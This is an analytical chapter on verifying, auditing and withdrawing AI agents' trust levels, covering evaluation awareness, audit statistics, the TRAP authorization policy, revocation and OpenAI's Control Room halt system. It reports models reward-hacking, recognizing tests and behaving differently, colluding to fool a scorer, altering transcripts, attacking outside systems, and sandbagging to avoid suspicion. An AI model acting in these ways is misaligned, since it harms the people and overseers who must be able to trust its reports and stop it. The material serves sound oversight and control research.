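In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case at Anthropic by training a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the version they started from never did. Yet it appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no obvious grader or no way to raise its score through misconduct, and ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed that anything was wrong.

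### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that someone is testing it. The ability to tell a test from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

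The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score for looking like a test than a randomly chosen real session does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest always did best. Even at 0.89, the real session gets the higher score about one time in nine.

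This is hard to measure. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. They found that all the models rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of other models. About 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions came from which model had written the transcript, which has nothing to do with whether the session was a test. The researchers corrected for part of this effect.

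An ability to recognize tests when asked doesn't mean that a model wonders about them unprompted, or acts on its suspicions. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 openly available models, of which 24 could recognize tests better than chance. Presenting a harmful request as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 effects of framing that they measured, 21 were statistically significant, more than the seven or so that chance alone would produce. But the different aspects of awareness were barely related, so no single score could predict how safely a model would behave in use.
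- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a test where the right answer was to refuse, and went ahead anyway.

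Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing in a simulation matters. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and tested two newer models in it. The newer models did something harmful in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test may overstate how dangerous they would be in reality. However, Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

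### When the evaluation itself is compromised

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked so they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

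A test score is good evidence only if the agents can't influence the scorer, and these agents spent days trying to influence it. The usual statistical formulas for a clean record also assume independent runs, but these agents shared discoveries and assigned each other work, so their runs were closer to one very large attempt than to 1,200 separate ones.

Agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but anyone who relied on the altered passages would have been auditing a false record.

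These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. This is only mildly reassuring, because the others may never have seen the messages. The setting was also unusual, because hacking was the assigned task. An agent that merges package updates has much less reason to look for such opportunities, but a company still shouldn't let it write to the log that its own promotion depends on.

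### Six ways to check a trust level

No single check covers all these problems, and each has a blind spot of its own:

| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Reviewers who overlook bad work | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Held-out scenarios | A model that does well only on familiar tests | Situations nobody thought of, and models that recognize tests |
| Outside testers | Weaknesses in a developer's own tests | Anything beyond their access or time |
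| Random audits of accepted work | Faults that got past reviewers | Rare faults, and faults the auditor can't recognize |
| Comparing tests with real use | A model that behaves better in tests | Misconduct that stays hidden in real use |
| Signed logs | A record from another version, or one that someone edited later | False entries that were false when signed |

Seeding faults means planting bad work on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands at the permission prompt was a test of this kind. The photo editor's team could put 20 known bad updates into the developers' normal queue, each with a favourable recommendation, and have software block them from merging. If the developers reject 12, their estimated catch rate is 60%, though with only 20 trials the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the faults they miss are never discovered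 later, the 2% bound on the agent's failure rate becomes 2/0.6, or about 3.3%. That is above the team's tolerance, so the agent should not have been promoted yet.

Held-out scenarios are tests that neither the model nor the people improving it have seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them unseen. A related technique, checking an agent's code with hidden test cases, may add less than expected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden test cases improved detection only minimally.

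Preparing for outside testing can itself reveal incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But outside testers depend on the company's cooperation. METR's team of three had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, no removal was important to its conclusions. Financial ties can also complicate outside testing. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

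A company needs tests that resemble real use if it wants to compare the two. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models could identify traditional evaluations much more easily than real traffic, while simulated deployments came far closer to real traffic. The photo editor's team replayed 400 old updates, which an agent could recognize as a test from their dates. New updates from the live queue would be harder to distinguish from normal work. The team could then check whether the agent makes more mistakes after its promotion than before.

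Another option is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a large difference as a sign that the evaluations are unrealistic. It also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Signed logs tie a track record to the system that earned it. For each task, software outside the agent's reach records the model version, the instructions, the tools and the result, then adds a digital signature. Each entry also contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if an entry is deleted or altered. If the supplier swaps the model, the log shows that the 236 recommendations came from the old one, but only if the version identifier also changes. The signature also can't correct a false entry if the agent can falsify what it appears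 to have done before the software signs it. The software should therefore record commands where they run, rather than copy the agent's account of them.

### How many random audits are enough?

A random audit re-examines work that has already been accepted. If a share *f* of that work is faulty and the auditor recognizes every fault, the formula behind the rule of three also gives the number of audits, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

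*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

At a fault rate of 2%, this gives 2.996/0.0202, or 149 audits. If the auditor recognizes only 60% of the faults, *f* becomes 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, and the number rises to 249:

| Share of accepted work that is faulty | Audits needed, perfect auditor | Audits needed, auditor who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

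The photo editor's agent handles about 720 merges a year, and letting it work alone saves about 60 hours of reviews. If a thorough audit takes half an hour, 149 audits take about 75 hours, which is more than the time saved. The team might settle for 30 audits a year, which take 15 hours. These have only a 45% chance of finding a fault if the fault rate is 2%, but a 96% chance if it has risen to 10%. They can therefore detect a serious decline with little work, but they can't reliably confirm that a good agent is still good.

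Random audits will probably miss a single disastrous merge. If one of the year's 720 merges contains a malicious package, 30 random audits have about a 4% chance of including it. The team has to rely on its other controls to guard against such a merge.

Auditors should probably look at the work before they read the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

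### Random errors and strategic behaviour

All these calculations assume that failures are accidents that happen at a steady rate. But an agent might misbehave only when it stands to gain a great deal and expects to get away with it. Three hundred minor package updates would never give it that chance. It would make the same occasional mistakes as a well-meaning agent of equal skill, so the two would be equally likely to produce the same record. If the team thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance its agent would misbehave this way, it should still think so afterwards.

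Bad conduct at low stakes is more informative than good conduct. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the habit may spread less easily in real work. Still, a company that catches its agent faking a trivial test result has reason to worry that the agent might also cheat when the stakes are higher.

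How common strategic behaviour is depends on what is counted. It is not rare for models to adjust their behaviour to whoever is grading them, at least in tests designed to bring this out. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts from such tests. They also cite an Anthropic report in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a slightly worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

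There is much less evidence of models behaving well for months so that they will be trusted later. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Even the model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat seemed to aim only for a high score on the current task. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases, includes 25 that involved both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

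A skeptic can correctly reply that a catalogue would never include successful concealment. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) shows that a kind of concealment is possible. The researchers trained a model that passed every static safety test as well as a safe model did, yet complied with harmful requests after a small change to its internal activity. Because they built the model to have that property, the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce one like it. If current models were hiding long-term plans, one would also expect developers to have found a few clumsy attempts in the many millions of transcripts they have searched, although most of those searches were for something else.

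Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because guessing what the grader wants works in almost any training environment, and developers keep doing more of this training. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do well on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, which is encouraging. But this is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems, since a good reward-seeker would also try to do well on the benchmark.

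Promoting a model can be dangerous even if it has no long-term plan. If it is careful only because a developer grades each recommendation, it may stop being careful when a promotion ends that grading. Random audits help with this, a benefit that the detection figures don't include. If a model acts to get good grades and can't predict which merges someone will examine, it has a reason to do all of them properly. This works only if the prospect of a later bad grade still affects the model's behavior, and it can't undo damage done before the audit.

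## How is trust withdrawn?

Suppose a random audit turns up a merge that broke the photo editor's export function. The team can block further merges of that package, make the update agent ask for approval again, or switch the agent off. These responses interrupt different amounts of work:

| Withdrawal | Usual trigger | Who or what may order it | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | The action breaks a rule, looks dangerous or relies on an outdated approval | Ordinary code, an action classifier or the person at the prompt | The task continues, and the agent may try another way |
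| Lowering a trust level | Failures add up, evidence stops applying or the model changes | A simple program or a person | Unfinished actions wait for a person's approval |
| Stopping the system | Signs of an attack, an escape or serious misconduct | A monitor or an authorized person | The job stops until a person has reviewed it |

A program may lower a level without a person's signature because a mistaken demotion usually costs only some extra reviewing.

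### Refusing an action that was approved earlier

Reference monitors and action classifiers refuse most bad actions immediately. It is harder to refuse an action that the software has already approved but not yet carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites an OWASP example in which a procurement agent gets permission for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent buys anyway under the earlier permission. This risk is why Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing old checks.

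The proposal's remedy is to number each state of an agent's authority, called an epoch. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. The software then cuts the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software compares the epoch numbers and refuses the order because they don't match. The agent can apply again under the new limit.

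This check has to happen immediately before the action takes effect. Even then, the limit could change between the check and the trade unless the receiving system performs both as a single step. In the proposal's tests, outdated orders were rejected before they reached a simulated broker, but the tests didn't cover performing the check and the trade as a single step.

### Why one threshold makes permissions flicker

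Lowering a trust level is difficult because the evidence is noisy. Suppose software scores an agent from 0 to 1 after each batch of work and lets it merge updates alone whenever the score is at least 0.65. If the score hovers around 0.65, the agent will keep losing and regaining the permission. A designer can prevent this with two thresholds, so that the agent loses the permission below 0.60 and regains it only at 0.70:

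| Batch | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | Merges alone | Merges alone |
| 2 | 0.64 | Needs approval | Merges alone |
| 3 | 0.66 | Merges alone | Merges alone |
| 4 | 0.63 | Needs approval | Merges alone |
| 5 | 0.67 | Merges alone | Merges alone |
| 6 | 0.58 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 7 | 0.66 | Merges alone | Needs approval |
| 8 | 0.71 | Merges alone | Merges alone |

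The permission changes six times with one threshold and twice with two. Engineers call the use of two thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. One drawback is that the current score alone no longer determines the permission. A score of 0.66 lets the agent merge alone in batch 1 but not in batch 7.

### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

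Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this general kind, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). At regular intervals, TRAP takes ratings from 0 to 1 of the agent's trust (*T*), stability (*S*) and current risk (*R*), and combines them into one score:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

The values 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six bands, which correspond to trust levels 0 to 5. The level then changes as follows:

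- **Up:** the agent rises one level after its score has been at least 0.05 above the top of its current band for three intervals in a row.
- **Down:** if the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent falls immediately to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
- **Hold:** in every other case, the level stays the same.

For example, an agent with *T* = 0.7, *S* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.2 scores 0.55, which puts it at level 3. If a failure changes the ratings to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the score falls to 0.24 and the agent drops straight to level 1. It then needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.40 to reach level 2. The weights and thresholds were chosen by hand rather than fitted to data.

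They compared TRAP with other policies on the same 100 simulated traces. Each trace had 100 intervals, with a sudden decline at interval 40 and the start of a recovery at interval 60. The static policy never changed the agent's level, and the symmetric policy required three consecutive scores in either direction:

| Policy | Intervals before first cut | Intervals from start of recovery to first rise | Rises during recovery with trust below 0.60 |
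|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never cut | Never rose | None |
| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 48.0% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.72 | 55.5% |

The last column shows a weakness of TRAP. More of its rises came while trust was still low, which Shihab and colleagues link to its faster recovery. Trust climbed throughout the recovery, so earlier rises tended to come at lower trust.

The faster recovery probably comes from TRAP's deeper cuts. TRAP drops the agent straight to the matching level, while the symmetric policy lowers it one level at a time and only when the score is clearly below the band. An agent under TRAP may therefore start recovering from a lower level, where the next step up requires a lower score. This would explain why TRAP raised the agent earlier than the symmetric policy on 34 of the 99 comparable traces, by about 19 intervals on average, and at the same time as it on the other 65. Some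 of the rises at low trust may only have restored a level that the symmetric policy never removed, which would make the weakness less worrying. A designer could also require a minimum trust rating for any rise, though the researchers didn't test this.

Slow declines are a bigger problem. TRAP lowers an agent's authority only when its score drops suddenly, so an agent whose score falls by 0.09 per interval keeps all its authority however low the score gets. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over ten intervals, TRAP never reduced the agent's authority. The agent had more authority than its score justified for 18.15 of the 20 intervals before recovery began, compared with 17.89 under the static policy and 10.28 under the symmetric one. TRAP was therefore no better than the static policy against a slow decline. They suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is,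 but they haven't tested it.

TRAP's levels also depend on an agent's history, as they would under any two-threshold rule. The researchers constructed histories that put agents with identical ratings at levels 0 and 3. They haven't run TRAP with a real agent, and the simulated levels carried no permissions. The simulation can reveal flaws in the rule, but not how well the rule would control a working system.

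### When the evidence no longer applies

Assurance-conditioned authorization ties each permission to the evidence that justified it. Under this proposal, evidence can be valid but not apply to current conditions. Suppose a company tests its trading agent in calm markets, and the market then crashes. The test results are still accurate, but they don't cover a crash. The software can lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. New evidence can restore the lost authority, up to a limit set by the person or company using the agent.

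A new model version can have the same effect as a crash, because under the proposal, authority doesn't automatically carry over to the new version. The photo editor's team could have the harness compare the model's version with the one in the signed promotion record before each run. If the versions differ, the agent would need approval for every merge until the team has new evidence.

TRAP would respond to the market crash only if the crash changed its ratings, and it would then lower the agent's overall level. The assurance-based design can act before anything goes wrong, and it can cut a spending limit while still letting the agent read market data. But it requires people to record which evidence depends on which conditions, and software to detect when those conditions change. The design would miss any condition nobody thought to record. The published tests cover only simulated trading,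 so there is little evidence yet of how much work this would take in practice.

### Credentials and sub-agents

A demotion has no effect while the agent can still use credentials from its old level. A credential is a secret or signed token that a program presents to show what it may do. If a token lasts 15 minutes, the company can withdraw the permission by not renewing the token, which the agent can then use for at most another 15 minutes. For high-risk powers, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends both short-lived permissions and an online check when the agent uses them. The online check removes that delay, but the agent can't work when the checking service is down.

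Each agent also needs its own identity. If ten agents share an account, the company can't disable one without disabling all ten, and the log won't show which one did the damage. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds two goals: a stolen credential should not work from another program or machine, and investigators should be able to trace every privileged action through the chain of agents that delegated it.

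Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Under the AOS rules, a sub-agent's permissions, budget and end time must stay within those of its parent, and the sub-agents' combined budgets can't exceed what the parent has left. If the update agent may merge three updates today, it could let one sub-agent merge two and another merge one, but it couldn't give each three. The software has to enforce these limits itself because, as *MasDrift* (2026) points out, a sub-agent can receive the task without the user's restrictions.

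These rules limit what the parent can pass on, but the parent may lose its own permissions later. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a sub-agent whose credential is still valid after its parent's standing has deteriorated. One solution is to work out the sub-agent's permissions again at every request:

current permissions = permissions the parent granted ∩ permissions the parent has now

If the update agent loses the right to merge, its sub-agents lose it at their next request. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also prevents an inactive parent from delegating anything new. For long tasks, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a change in permissions must interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start would miss the change.

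Withdrawing trust is harder when several agents have authorized the same agent. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorize a third agent. If the company withdraws the billing agent's authorization, the third agent should lose its access to billing but keep its access to the calendar. Disabling every agent authorized directly or indirectly by the billing agent would remove the calendar access too. It could also fail to remove enough, because, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), one of those agents may already have passed a message or a prepared transaction to a program outside the group.

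### A working halt at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. One of them is Control Room, a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it covers every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

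1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly reuses earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. The halt also doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into their own programs, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

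The 35 seconds start only once someone or something has decided to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training used a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only about two and a half hours after that. A company could shorten this delay by automatically stopping a flagged job unless a person clears it within, say, half an hour, though this would cause more unnecessary stops.

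OpenAI also monitors agents that outside developers build on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system can stop a conversation automatically only if the format of the requests shows that they belong together. For some other requests it can only send alerts, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces at all. After a stop, developers should not retry automatically. They should keep the records and have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, even though an alert may be a false alarm.

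Developers can restore a stopped AI system in stages. IT Brief New Zealand describes an internal OpenAI model that worked on tasks for long periods and took actions its users hadn't authorized. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring the model for restricted use. OpenAI says the new monitor follows the whole task and can pause the session. After a separate halt over security risks, the company assessed individual jobs before letting them resume and reduced standing privileges, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

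### What withdrawal can't undo

OpenAI monitors outside developers' agents while they run rather than checking each action beforehand, so an agent may have finished a harmful action before anyone notices. Stopping a model's output also doesn't by itself stop a script the model has already started.

Some damage can be undone by *rollback*, which restores an earlier state. The photo editor's developers can use version control to reverse a bad merge, but if they have built on it for three weeks, they will have to repair that work too. They can't recall a version that users have already installed. If the agent leaks a password, the company can change it, but it has no similar fix for a leaked contract. If the agent sends a misleading email, the company can only send a correction.

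Delaying an action gives the company time to stop it before it takes effect. For example, the software could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes. If an action can't be delayed or reversed, the company has to check it beforehand, because withdrawing trust afterwards comes too late.

A company may also hesitate to stop an agent it depends on. Stopping the update agent would give developers about five extra hours of reviews a month, so the team would probably do it without much argument. An agent that answers all the customers' emails would be harder to stop, because the backlog would be obvious within an hour, while people might never see the harm that stopping it prevented. The company can prepare by keeping some staff in practice at the agent's work and by letting someone outside the affected department order a halt.

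Poor communication can also slow a response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the company began stopping the evaluation runs only on 19 July. The leaders who handled a related incident in early July hadn't known how significant the messages were. Once OpenAI understood the danger, it did halt expensive work, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident until 1 October.

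### How strict should demotion be?

One merge that exposes the publishing keys should end the update agent's promotion immediately. For ordinary bad merges, the team has to choose a number. The agent makes about 60 merges a month, and the table compares an agent with a 0.5% failure rate with one whose rate has risen to 5%:

| Demote after | Chance of demoting the 0.5% agent within a year | Chance of demoting the 5% agent within a month |
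|---|---|---|
| 2 bad merges in a month | 36% | 81% |
| 3 bad merges in a month | 4% | 58% |

A mistaken demotion adds only about five hours of reviews a month, so the team could reasonably choose the stricter rule. But these figures hold only if the team learns of every bad merge, and the rule itself may make that less likely.

Suppose the agent discovers that one of last week's merges broke something. If honestly reporting the problem counts toward demotion and staying silent doesn't, the agent can keep its permissions more easily by staying silent. Demotion doesn't retrain the model, but the developer might later train a new version on records in which honest reports led to worse results. The company might also choose the model with the fewest recorded failures, which favors a model that hides its failures. A model that reads the demotion rule in its instructions might even change its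 behavior to avoid demotion. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed their behavior according to what they believed the grader rewarded.

Let *r* be the penalty for reporting a failure, *d* the penalty for hiding one, and *q* the chance that a hidden failure is discovered. A system that responds to such incentives has reason to hide a failure if *qd* < *r*. Suppose hidden failures could be discovered only through the photo editor's 30 audits a year, which would cover about one merge in 24. To remove that reason, the penalty for hiding a failure would have to be more than 24 times the penalty for reporting it. Another reason to penalize concealment much more harshly is that it casts doubt on every other record that relied on the agent's word.

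Honesty can't fully protect an agent from demotion, since an agent that breaks 5% of its merges does the same damage whether or not it reports the failures. The team can reduce the agent's incentive to hide failures by counting every merge that developers have to reverse, whoever noticed the problem. Reporting a failure then does no extra harm to the agent's record if someone would have found it anyway. Whoever trains the agent should also avoid scoring honest reports lower than silence.

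An agent shouldn't lose its trust level for admitting it can't do a task. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The photo editor's agent can instead refer a doubtful update to a developer, and the team doesn't count this as a failure. Referring every update would save no time, but it wouldn't break anything.

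## What does each stance cost as capabilities grow?

When the photo editor's update agent refers a doubtful update to a developer, the company spends about five minutes of the developer's time. That is money well spent if the update would have broken something, and a waste if it was harmless. Software that distrusts its model pays for a great many checks like this one. A rough inequality shows which of them are worth the price:

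*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *q* is the chance that the check catches a harmful action, *L* is the loss if the action goes through, and *c* is the cost of the check. The similar rule for Chen's survival game left out *q* because it assumed a reliable check. More capable models can change all four terms, and some of these changes work against each other.

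### What a check is worth

Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage, and a developer spends half a minute, worth $0.50, reading each command before approving it. These are invented values. An unchecked command then costs the company $5 on average. How much of that a check saves depends on who or what makes it, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supplies measured catch rates:

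| Checker | Catch rate | Saving per check |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $0.25 |
| Action classifier | 89% | $4.45 |

The average tester is barely worth the $0.50. A tester who has already answered fifty prompts saves only half of what the reading costs. With these values, a $0.50 check has to catch at least 10% of harmful commands to break even. The classifier catches well over that share, and it probably costs far less than $0.50, since Anthropic describes its overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call.

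At these values, having a person also review the commands the classifier allows would save less than three cents per command, because the testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. The possible loss would have to be nearly $900,000 for this review to cover its cost.

Some commands put a lot at risk. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, for *Running auto mode in production*. Kunsman normally uses auto mode, but he checks each tool call himself when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

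### Better models with wider permissions

A better model should make fewer harmful mistakes per action, and in some tests the improvement is large. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, so it covers a failure the company already knew about and had good reason to fix. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks more often than Sol did. A new version can therefore lower *p* for one kind of harm and raise it for another.

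A company that gets a better agent will probably also give it more to do. The table extends the invented example:

| Agent | *p* | *L* | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5.00 |
| Better agent, same permissions | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Better agent that may also publish releases | 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | $20.00 |

If the permissions stay the same, even a perfect $0.50 check only breaks even, and the company can reasonably stop asking the developer. Once the agent can publish releases, its expected loss per action is four times that of its more error-prone predecessor, and even the average tester's check is worth $2.72. A lower error rate can therefore lead a company to grant broader permissions that require more checking than before. An agent that acts ten times as often also needs a *p* ten times lower to keep the yearly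 loss the same.

The table treats *p* and *L* as independent, which they aren't when attackers are involved. An attacker will work much harder to hijack an agent that can publish software to every customer than one that sorts bug reports. An estimate of *p* from low-stakes work will therefore be too low for a high-stakes job, even if the model is the same.

Greater capability also affects *q*, but the effect depends on the kind of check. A list of forbidden commands works only if its author foresaw the dangerous ones, and a stronger model will find more that the author missed. An action classifier is also a model, so its developer can improve it along with the agent, but it may not keep up. A proof checker becomes more useful as models improve, because a stronger model can write more of the required proofs but still can't get an invalid one accepted.

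Stronger models have also become harder to hijack, which reduces the main benefit of designs such as FIDES. If such a design blocks as many useful tasks as before, the company loses the same amount of work for a smaller gain in protection. Some of the benefit may return if attackers adapt to the new models.

### Longer tasks cost more to review

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would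 pass 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

Half of the tasks at the 50% horizon still fail, so somebody has to find out which ones. If a review takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the bill grows like this:

| Length of task | Review time | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | $6 |
| 27 hours | 2.7 hours | $162 |
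| 270 hours | 27 hours | $1,620 |

Reviewing an hour's worth of work takes the same time in every row, but the agents produce many more hours' worth, and the company still has the same reviewers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once. If four sessions each did ten hours' worth of work a day, reviewing that work at this rate would take half of his working day.

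A reviewer in that position will be tempted to skim, and skimming lowers both *c* and *q*. A tenth is also optimistic for work the reviewer doesn't fully understand. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. That is speculation about whole societies, but a single company could stop understanding its own code much sooner if only agents have read it.

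Nuro partly avoids the problem by giving its overnight agents tasks with a clear numerical score, so a program can check whether each attempt was an improvement. This makes *c* tiny. But an agent could raise its score without doing better work, so the company still has to check for this now and then.

Review costs may rise more slowly than the METR trend suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but an error as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

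Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' figures are more typical, agents will need help much sooner than the benchmark implies. Reviewers would then check shorter pieces of work, but a company using the agents would also get less done without people.

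### Losses that an average hides

An agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance per action of losing $50,000 has the same expected loss, $5 per action, as an agent with a 1-in-10-million chance of losing $50 million, so the inequality justifies the same checks for both. Over 20,000 actions a year, the first agent causes about two losses, and the company can budget $100,000 for them. The second agent has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a loss that would close the company. The company would then have no later years without losses to offset it.

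A track record doesn't help with the second agent either, because by the rule of three, showing that *p* is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean runs.

It makes more sense for a company to decide first how much it could survive losing, and to refuse or redesign any permission that could cost more. It can then apply the inequality to the remaining permissions. Backups and sandboxes may change whether a check is worthwhile. If the agent works on a copy that the company can restore for $1,000, the expected loss at the original error rate falls from $5 to $0.10 per command. Even a perfect check would then save less than the $0.50 it costs, so using a copy makes thousands of approvals unnecessary.

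The limit has to cover total spending, though. An agent allowed to spend $1,000 per purchase can lose $500,000 if it makes 500 bad purchases before anyone checks. A hundred copies of the agent could each reach their limit on the same day for the same reason, so the company also needs a combined limit for all of them.

### What distrust costs

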